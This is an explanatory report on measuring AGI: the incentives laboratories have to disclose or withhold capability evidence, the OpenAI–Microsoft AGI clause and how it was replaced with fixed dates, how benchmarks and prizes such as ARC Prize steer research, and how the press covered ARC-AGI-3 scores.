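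A company may also want to avoid alarming the public. The journalist suggested this motive for OpenAI's vague five-level scale, and it is equally unproven. But alarm can also be good publicity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and published summaries of its benchmark results. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this episode to introduce another motive for silence. Competitors can learn from news of a dangerous ability how far ahead a laboratory is.

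In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets others protect themselves, which benefits the laboratory too. But a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory has made a breakthrough, and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory loses more if that happens because it has a bigger lead.

Suppose 60% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced. A warning is worth 4 to any laboratory, before subtracting the cost of preparing it, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. The rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced.

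In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 2 from a warning and issues one only if preparing it costs less than 2, which is true 20% of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 and issues a warning 30% of the time. Out of 100 laboratories, 12 advanced and 12 less advanced ones issue warnings. With that mix, the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up, so it is willing to do so only half the time.

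Advanced laboratories stay silent more often than the others, so silence is, if anything, a sign of strength, which is the opposite of Grossman and Milgrom's conclusion. Rewarding laboratories for reporting does not remove the problem. If a warning is worth 5 instead of 4, both kinds of laboratory issue more warnings, but the rival also speeds up after 62.5% of them instead of 50%.

Ding's model covers warnings, not benchmark scores, but a high score reveals progress even more directly. Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to such news. OpenAI has said that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its programme for giving selected users access to its cybersecurity tools after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, although Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement caused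 the expansion. It is still conjecture that any laboratory has hidden a benchmark score to avoid alerting rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to discover a successful case.

OpenAI had yet another reason to be careful about claims of AGI, because its contract with Microsoft attached commercial consequences to the term.

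## How did the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft affect the incentive to test?

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. No other publicly known contract has tied so much money to that question, so this one should have produced a serious test of AGI if money alone could. Yet neither company appears to have published a test for the purpose, and they eventually replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can only infer each side's interests from announcements and press reports.

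### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes this passage and the later versions in order.

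The word "pre-AGI" implied that the licence would eventually end. According to the Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (Huxiu, 2026), OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI had insisted on this so that AGI would not become one company's private property. Huxiu also reports that the contract did not clearly define AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined it in terms of economically valuable work, but Willison points out that a contract that depends on the date of AGI needs a more concrete definition.

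OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding that it had reached AGI, because it could then have sold its best systems without Microsoft, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) attributed much of Microsoft's market leadership in AI to the partnership. Huxiu puts Microsoft's income from it at about $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, although $23 billion of that came from selling computing power, which OpenAI would still have needed after AGI.

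A public test with a pass mark would have limited the OpenAI board's discretion over when to declare AGI. The board could hardly have declared it after a low score, and would have had to explain any delay after a high one. Microsoft therefore had more reason than OpenAI to want a test, provided it was hard to pass. The possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI bargaining power whether or not anyone could measure AGI. Declaring AGI would have antagonised OpenAI's largest backer, and the company never did so while the clause was in force.

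### AGI as $100 billion in profits

Microsoft committed another $10 billion in January 2023. Nearly two years later, The Information reported how the 2023 agreement defined AGI, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

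OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns, so under this definition the company would reach AGI at roughly the point where it could pay those capped returns in full. That is a sensible point to end an investor's rights, but it has little to do with how intelligent the company's systems are.

Profit is much easier to verify than ability, because accountants can audit it and nobody has to agree on a harness or recruit a human baseline. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. Suppose two companies own equally capable AI systems. One has no serious rival and earns $100 billion. The other competes with five similar products, has to charge little more than its costs, and earns $2 billion. Under a profit definition, only the first company has AGI. A company that spends all its income on new data centres would not have AGI either, however capable its models were.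 A profit definition could also count products that are not AGI, since an iPhone can earn billions.

Part of the advantage of using profit is lost under the reported wording, because judging an "ability to generate" profits requires a forecast. Auditors can confirm what OpenAI earned last year, but not what a new model could earn over the next ten years. OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed about such a forecast almost as easily as about the meaning of intelligence.

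Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that the definition favoured Microsoft and would keep the partnership in place "basically forever". OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for revenue of about $4 billion in 2024. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, OpenAI would have needed 25 years at that rate to reach $100 billion. Thurrott assumed that the threshold meant annual profits, but the reported wording refers to a total. With fast growth and a forecast instead of booked profits, OpenAI might have been able to argue much sooner that it had met the definition.

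It is also unclear whether the board kept its power to declare AGI. Huxiu describes the profit threshold as an additional trigger, which would have left OpenAI free to declare AGI on other grounds. The Information's word "only" suggests that the board could not do so until the company met the threshold.

If The Information's version is right, the end of Microsoft's rights depended on profit, so the contract gave neither side much reason to pay for a test of ability. A perfect score on every benchmark would not have ended those rights, except perhaps by supporting a profit forecast.

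### A panel without a published standard

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI no longer had the final decision, but it still chose when to start the process by declaring AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or explain who would appoint them, what evidence they would examine or what standard they would apply. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have appointed a panel or published any criteria in the six months before they changed the terms again.

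In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they did not disclose the definition. If it was still the one based on profits, the expert panel would have had to judge a business forecast.

One advantage of a panel over a named benchmark is that experts could have chosen new tests as the old ones saturated. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models ran to 2032, while ARC-AGI-3 saturated in less than eight months. Any test that the companies had written into the contract in 2025 would probably have been useless long before the contract ended.

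Without a published standard, the choice of experts could have decided the result. A panel that shared Chollet's view and one that followed OpenAI's Charter could honestly have reached different conclusions about the same model. Both companies therefore had at least as much reason to care about who was on the panel as about the tests.

Less depended on the panel's verdict on AGI than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products after AGI. The verdict could still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Thurrott gives as 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion a year, a finding of AGI one year earlier would save OpenAI $4 billion. Microsoft would lose the same amount, but it now owned about 27% of OpenAI and would recover about $1.1 billion through the value of its shares, ignoring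 tax, leaving a net loss of about $2.9 billion.

Microsoft also had a small reason to welcome an early finding of AGI. Until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft had to limit the computing power it used to develop its own AGI with OpenAI's technology. These limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so removing them would hardly have made up for the lost revenue.

### Why the two sides could not easily agree on a test

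Both companies could easily have afforded a test costing a few million dollars, but finding one they both wanted would have been harder.

Suppose a finding of AGI would transfer $10 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI. If the standard for AGI is vague, the companies go to court, where each has an even chance of winning and pays $0.5 billion in costs. OpenAI can expect to gain $4.5 billion (half of $10 billion, minus its costs), and Microsoft can expect to lose $5.5 billion.

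Now suppose someone proposes a public test that would settle the matter without a court case, and that OpenAI's model has a probability p of passing. OpenAI's expected gain is 10p billion dollars, and Microsoft's expected loss is the same. OpenAI prefers the test if 10p is more than 4.5, and Microsoft prefers it if 10p is less than 5.5. Both therefore accept the test only if:

0.45 < p < 0.55

Microsoft would rather go to court than agree to a test the model is likely to pass, and OpenAI would rather go to court if the model is likely to fail. The companies can therefore agree to a test only while the result is fairly uncertain, although higher legal costs widen the range of probabilities that both would accept. With a public benchmark, that uncertainty soon disappears because anyone with access to the model can run the test.

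OpenAI would also have known more than Microsoft about its unreleased models. Microsoft would have had good reason to distrust any test OpenAI proposed, because OpenAI might already have run it in private. Once billions of dollars depended on the score, OpenAI would have had a much stronger incentive to train for that test.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable because the terms were unclear and the sums were huge. The companies changed the terms before any public dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

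### Dates instead of a measurement

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud services that can sell access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any |
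| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. It had previously paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

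Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so it doesn't rule out a small remaining role for AGI in either. Later remarks by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggest that AGI has no such role.

The new terms gave each company some protection. A declaration of AGI could no longer stop the payments to Microsoft before 2030, and OpenAI no longer risked paying indefinitely. The October announcement had given no end date for the payments other than AGI, so they could have continued forever if the panel never confirmed that AGI had been reached. A fixed date also avoids the legal costs in the invented example, and the companies don't have to agree on a test or on a model's chance of passing it.

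OpenAI's agreement to keep paying Microsoft through 2030, even if AGI was verified sooner, is weak evidence on its own that OpenAI didn't expect verification before then. At $4 billion a year, giving up the right to stop paying after a finding at the end of 2028 would have cost it $8 billion. But in return OpenAI got a cap on its payments and the freedom to use other cloud companies.

The change shows that two companies with ample money and close access to the models were willing to settle a matter worth billions of dollars by set dates instead of by an assessment of AGI. It is not good evidence that they had tried to measure AGI and failed. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract.

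When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The blog Tech Trenches quotes him as saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

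Under the October terms, the same remarks could have started an argument over whether OpenAI had made the declaration the panel was supposed to verify. Microsoft could have cited the lower of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and OpenAI the higher. Under the April terms, neither score affected what OpenAI owed.

OpenAI's executives could also disagree in public about how close the company was to AGI without contractual consequences. Huxiu notes that about a week before the briefing, chief executive Sam Altman had said the company was not quite at AGI, while chief research officer Mark Chen put it 80% of the way there. Tech Trenches says OpenAI left its own test of economic work, presumably GDPval, out of Astra's launch materials.

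Siegler regards AGI as a marketing term that OpenAI can now use without downside. Huxiu infers no motive from the order of events, since companies change contracts for many commercial reasons. Whatever the motive, the April agreement removed a financial reason for OpenAI to be careful about claiming AGI and the main financial reason for Microsoft to demand proof.

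## How does the lack of an accepted measure affect research direction?

Researchers need some way to tell whether a new method works better than an old one, so they can't replace that judgement with a date, as OpenAI and Microsoft could with a judgement about AGI. Most researchers use shared benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark affects what they work on. Some people think the lack of an accepted AGI test has pushed research towards whatever is easy to score, while others think an accepted test would make research even narrower.

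### How benchmarks steer research

Publication is the oldest way in which benchmarks influence research direction. Koch and Peterson, as described by Eriksson and colleagues, argue that if a high-status publication requires a record score, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Anyone can propose a new benchmark, but Branford and Kraft point out that few become shared standards, so most researchers compete on benchmarks that others created.

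Sponsors also use benchmarks to attract people to a problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a face-recognition challenge, because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix ran a contest from 2006 to 2009 to get better film recommendations.

The most direct route for today's developers is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at practice tasks. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people who build or buy such tasks. Many of the tasks look just like benchmark items, such as fixing a faulty program so that it passes its tests. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more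 than $1 billion on training environments within a year.

There is less evidence on hiring. Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs building these environments, and one interviewee thought the best candidates were probably people who had created widely used benchmarks.

### From speech recognition to "general" benchmarks

Modern benchmarking began with speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what became known as the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, list its three parts: public training data, competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*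 (2025), DARPA had the authority and the money to make the framework the norm.

Other fields copied the idea with less thought about the tasks. In 1987, the University of California, Irvine, opened an online collection of datasets, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, credits to a graduate student, David Aha. Researchers spent years competing to classify the irises and mushrooms in these datasets. In 2012, the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that this work had apparently not affected botany or the study of fungi.

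ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had far more influence. It was the basis of an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won with a much lower error rate than its rivals. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers responded to deep learning, treats this result as the start of the field's shift to large neural networks. Within a year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others had founded a conference on the subject.

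Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks, but object to treating ImageNet as a test of vision in general, or GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, as a test of language understanding in general. GLUE's developers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing, and no theory of language determined the final list. In 2021, Microsoft nevertheless called a high score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

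Raji and colleagues also describe how a benchmark can favour one kind of method. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to focus on programs that search through long sequences of moves and to neglect other problems and approaches. Large image collections later favoured methods that needed a lot of data. The paper explicitly sets AGI aside, but its main objection applies even more strongly to AGI tests, which have to represent a much larger subject than vision or language.

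### Does effort go to what is easy to score?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is and a program can check many answers quickly and reliably.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, which produces 640,000 answers. If a program checks each answer in one second, 100 computers can finish in under two hours. If a person takes ten minutes per answer, the checking takes about 107,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

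Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to check would have difficulty becoming popular. If so, we have few results on hard-to-check tasks, and can't tell how much harder it is to train AI to do them.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, although people do 88% of management work and 70% of legal work on computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience",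 since programming tasks are easy to describe and their results are easy to check.

The number of tasks is a rough measure of effort, because one influential benchmark with 100 tasks can attract more work than an ignored one with 10,000. A focus on programming may also help other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because people can use software almost anywhere. Still, the gap for management and law is too large for counting errors alone to explain.

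Benchmarks also tend to leave out the difficulties of working with other people. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personnel officer who must work out employees' official starting dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of it is conflicting or confidential. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks the paper examined, only 118 (23%) were described as including any such organisational difficulty. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which sells training data and environments to AI companies and could profit from demand for more realistic tests.

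Difficulty of scoring does not fully explain why some abilities have few good tests. Burnell and colleagues found that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were the least covered. Social cognition is hard to score, because it is hard to judge whether someone handled an awkward conversation well without asking people. But a program can easily test attention by checking whether a model found the one relevant fact among many distractions. Testers can also measure part of metacognition by asking a model how confident it is and comparing the reply with how often it is right. Tests of learning are easy to score but take a lot of work to write, since the material has to be new to the model.

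Besides ease of scoring, commercial value probably influences which tasks AI developers work on. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies look for tasks that are both valuable and measurable. Few customers ask for a model with better attention, although they may benefit from one. Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking, while demand for routine office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is growing quickly. Developers' priorities can therefore change without an accepted AGI test.

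An accepted test might not correct the imbalance either. ARC-AGI, the best-known candidate, consists of puzzles and games that a program can score instantly, so developers can train for it without solving the problem of judging vague work. A test that covered social cognition properly would probably need human judges, which would make it expensive to run and hard to train on.

### The leaderboard as a contest

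A shared test could also make all developers' models alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study when competition produces capability monoculture, in which competing models have the same relative strengths and weaknesses. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several abilities to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. With two developers, each one's payoff is:

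u = Σ w × σ(θ − θ′) − c

Here θ is the developer's capability in one ability, θ′ is its rival's, and w is the weight of that ability on the leaderboard. The function σ turns the difference between the two into a chance of winning, which is 50% when the capabilities are equal. The sum covers all the abilities, and c is the cost of the total investment.

The simplest example has two developers, A and B, and two equally weighted abilities, called mathematics and coding. If A invests x in mathematics, its capability there is ln(1 + x). The same investment in coding would give it a quarter as much. B has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment subtracts 1/18 of a point, where winning every comparison is worth one point.

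Suppose A invests one unit in mathematics and nothing in coding, while B does the reverse. Each has a capability of ln 2, or 0.69, in its strong field and zero in the other. With a logistic curve for σ, A wins two thirds of the mathematics comparisons and one third of the coding ones. To see whether A should change its plan, we can work out what it would gain per unit from investing slightly more in each field:

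- Mathematics: ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18
- Coding: ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36

In each line, the first number is the ability's weight, the second is how quickly the chance of winning rises with capability, and the third is how much capability an extra unit of investment adds. An extra unit invested in mathematics would return exactly one unit, and one invested in coding would return only half a unit. A therefore has no reason to change its plan, and neither does B. Complete specialisation remains stable as long as each developer is at most half as productive in its weak field as in its strong one.

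If both developers are equally good at both subjects, each invests 1.25 units in mathematics and 1.25 in coding, and each wins half of the comparisons in both. They invest two and a half times as much as the specialists did but win no more often.

Suppose instead that mathematics counts for 80% and coding for 20%. Each of the two identical developers now invests 2.6 units in mathematics and nothing in coding, because the first unit of coding would bring in at most 0.05 points and cost 0.056. An ability that the leaderboard does not cover has a weight of zero, so in this model no developer would invest in it for its own sake.

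Raman and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Developers that turn investment into capability in similar ways end up with similar profiles, provided the competition is stable enough that small differences between them stay small. Lasting differences in what each ability costs them keep their profiles different. But in another of their examples, two developers invest in entirely different things and still end up with almost identical profiles.

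### What happened on LMArena and OpenRouter

Raman and colleagues examined whether real developers had converged, using LMArena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 for 422 models from 59 organisations. They compared each developer's best model in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, after subtracting the developer's overall strength and the average for each category.

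There was little evidence of a single common profile across developers. Models from Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or stayed below expectation in every quarter. The differences between categories grew and then shrank.

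Developers also improved more in categories where they were further behind. For each additional ten points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%.

According to data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers whose models people used there rose by a factor of 2.7 from January 2025 to August 2026. The effective number accounts for market share, so two developers with equal shares count as two, but two with a 90–10 split count as only 1.2. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, so its figures may overstate diversity in the wider market.

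These results are evidence against the idea that competition makes all models interchangeable. Developers may still all neglect the same abilities, because subtracting the average for each category removes any change that all developers share. If every company doubled its work on coding and ignored creative writing, their relative profiles could look the same as before. The eight categories also come from chatbot conversations, and none directly tests learning or attention. Raman and colleagues warn that their data do not show that leaderboards caused any of these patterns.

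### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also includes customers, investors, a regulator and the news media. It simulates six AI companies competing over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, and simple rules do so in others.

Dave and colleagues assumed the parts of their simulation that matter most for research direction. They describe every AI system by six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. They set by hand how much each of 13 benchmarks depends on each ability, and how much each of 51 groups of customers needs it. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. The simulated companies try to work out what the benchmarks reward and invest accordingly. The simulation cannot be evidence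 that benchmarks steer research, because Dave and colleagues built in that assumption.

What the simulation did produce is a result about secret tests. Dave and colleagues compared each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of the 13 benchmarks but grew on three, including clinical and legal reasoning. (They assumed that a private version measures a slightly different mix of abilities from the public one.)

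A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a company focuses on reasoning because most benchmarks reward it, and its model scores 80% on reasoning and 50% on medical knowledge. If the public clinical test is weighted 65% toward knowledge and 35% toward reasoning, the model scores 60.5%. If the private version is weighted 45% toward knowledge and 55% toward reasoning, the same model scores 66.5%, although it is no more useful to doctors who need medical knowledge.

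The choice of initial benchmarks also affected the results. When the initial set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never grew in the rule-based runs. This suggests that early benchmarks can affect how informative later ones are, but that hypothesis still needs testing. Dave and colleagues say the simulation "predicts no real market".

### ARC Prize as a test of redirection

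ARC Prize is closer to an experiment, because its founders offered money to redirect research. ARC-AGI had existed since 2019, so we can compare the years before and after the large prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier contests offered $20,000 in 2020 and $100,000 in both 2022 and 2023. ARC Prize launched in June 2024 with an advertised pool of $1 million, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%, $50,000 for the leading entries and $75,000 for papers.

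The contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries in five months. Nobody won the grand prize, but the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. Over the previous four years, it had risen from about 20% to 33%. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven startups had changed their priorities to work on the benchmark and that large companies had started internal projects. It did not name any of these companies or say how many people they assigned to the work.

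Earlier winners had mostly relied on brute-force search, but the new leaders used language models in one of two ways, or combined the two. Some had a model write candidate programs and tested each against the examples in the puzzle. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle and reached 43% on a separate leaderboard that allowed more computing power. Others used test-time training, which adapts a model to each puzzle. They included the official winners, the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

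The prize spread test-time training but did not produce the idea. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were already using it in 2023, and their team, MindsAI, held the 33% record before the contest began. MindsAI also achieved the 55.5% score, but gave up its claim to a prize because it did not want to publish its code. Other teams knew roughly how its method worked, and built and published their own versions. Language models were improving at the same time, so the prize doesn't account for the whole 22-point rise.

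The effect seems to have lasted into a second year, when the number of teams hardly changed but the number of papers nearly doubled from 47 (ARC Prize, 2025). The winning paper described a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only seven million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Another network, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it saw the puzzle, scored 20%. Large language models have billions of parameters, so these researchers were clearly trying something different. This is good evidence that a benchmark with prize money can change what small teams work on.

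### Would reasoning models have come anyway?

ARC Prize says it helped change opinion in 2024, when many people stopped expecting AGI to come just from larger models and more data. As evidence of the change, it cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The dates make it unlikely that the prize led to either system. DeepMind published AlphaProof in July 2024, a month after the prize launched, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. Developers usually need much longer than that to invent a training method and build a frontier model with it. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI also trained o1 on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which would have been available and valuable without ARC-AGI.

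The benchmark was five years old by then and may have influenced researchers before anyone offered $1 million, but no public record shows that it influenced the design of o1. Its better-documented contribution came afterwards, when o3's score persuaded many people that reasoning models were a real advance. That may have drawn money and researchers to the new approach sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

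ARC Prize changed what small teams and some startups worked on, and led large developers to report a new score. Those developers probably would have made their most important change of method without it.

### The case against a single goal

Many researchers would not want an AGI benchmark to have more influence than this. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI makes six existing problems worse:

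- People use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Luck, money or fashion decides which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The field leaves out other disciplines and the people its products affect.

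Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one general goal, and spreading computing power across different approaches. They are also sceptical of ARC-AGI. Its founders wanted to make research more varied, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect it to become another leaderboard for people to chase, with extra publicity.

The history of deep learning gives some support to this concern. Eriksson and colleagues report Koch and Peterson's argument that several other families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014, partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. *Position* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences judge machine-learning papers by their ideas instead of small gains on a leaderboard. It also cites evidence that the winner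 of a comparison often depends on which test set is used.

The same history supports the opposite view. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it produced striking results on a benchmark they all understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite the long neglect of deep learning as an example of a field choosing its goals badly. A shared benchmark helped deep learning gain acceptance, and may later have put competing methods at a disadvantage.

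Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that better definitions, which Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" tries to provide, could solve these problems. But they argue that people value AGI as a goal mainly because it unites the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also argue that the word will attract hype however carefully researchers define it. The announcements that accompanied GPT-6 Astra make the point about hype convincing. The point about unity is weaker when applied to measurement. A profile of ten faculties, such as Burnell and colleagues propose, would give researchers ten targets and could draw attention to abilities that few now study. It would narrow research much less than a single number, as long as people did not combine the ten scores into one.

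Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the variety of abilities that developers work on with the variety of methods they use. An accepted test could increase the first while reducing the second. ImageNet affected methods, whereas the complaint about mathematics and code is mainly about abilities. ARC-AGI seems to have made methods more varied among small teams, but signs of overfitting in Gemini's answers suggest that ARC-AGI material had become well represented in at least one large developer's training data.

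### What evidence could separate the two views

A controlled comparison would help most. Suppose testers choose eight neglected abilities on which models score 30%. They publish tests for four, chosen at random, and keep the tests for the other four secret. A year later, models score 70% on the abilities with public tests and 50% on the others. If nothing else differs, 20 points of the 40-point increase on the publicly tested abilities come from general progress and the other 20 from publishing the tests.

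The testers would also need secret tests of the four published abilities, in a different format. If models scored about 70% on those too, publication would have led developers to improve the abilities themselves. If they scored only 50%, developers would have gained only practice at the published format. The testers could also compare progress on the four unpublished abilities with the year before, to check whether the public tests had drawn effort away from them. A slowdown would support the concern that an accepted measure narrows research.

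Google's 2026 contest allows a rough version of this comparison, because it produced new tests for five faculties at once. But Google chose these faculties because they lacked good tests, so they may differ from the others in ways that also affect progress. Purchases of training environments would be more direct evidence. If suppliers disclosed how many tasks they sold in each field, researchers could see whether orders in a field rose after a new benchmark for it appeared, and whether orders in other fields fell. Suppliers and developers keep most of these figures private.

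The variety of methods is easier to study because ARC Prize requires its winners to publish their code. Researchers could classify each year's leading entries and count the different approaches. A growing number would be evidence against the claim that a prominent AGI benchmark narrows research, at least among teams that enter contests.

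## What do benchmarks tell the public about AI progress?

Most people learn about a benchmark from a headline or a company's announcement rather than its technical report, so they often don't see the conditions under which a score was achieved. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example because journalists covered it twice within six months and reached opposite conclusions.

### ARC-AGI-3 in March

In its announcement of 25 March 2026, ARC Prize summarized the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* in one line: humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. The 100% meant only that at least two people had finished each game, while the 0.26% was GPT-5.4's average score under the benchmark's efficiency formula.

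Two days later, Skila AI's *ARC-AGI-3 Just Broke Every Frontier Model* (2026) gave the human score as "One hundred percent" and said the gap between humans and models "reveals that scaling alone won't reach AGI". Another news site used the headline *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmark Shows Top AI Models Fail at General Reasoning*.

A short news story can include the conditions behind a benchmark score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were not measured on the same scale, and explained the squared scoring rule and the choice of human baseline.

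The missing conditions exaggerated the gap, but GPT-5.4 was still very bad at the games. Its average of 0.26% over 55 games adds up to about 14 percentage points. In a game with six levels, finishing the first level at human speed is worth 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%. GPT-5.4 therefore earned about as much credit as a player who finished the first level of three such games at that speed and nothing else.

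Scores for a few models on one date don't support the conclusion about scaling, because they can't show what larger models will do. To test that conclusion, researchers would need to check whether larger models score higher than smaller ones that are otherwise alike.

### ARC-AGI-3 in September

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, states in its opening paragraph that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but doesn't name the harness there. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores the same day: 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory tools.

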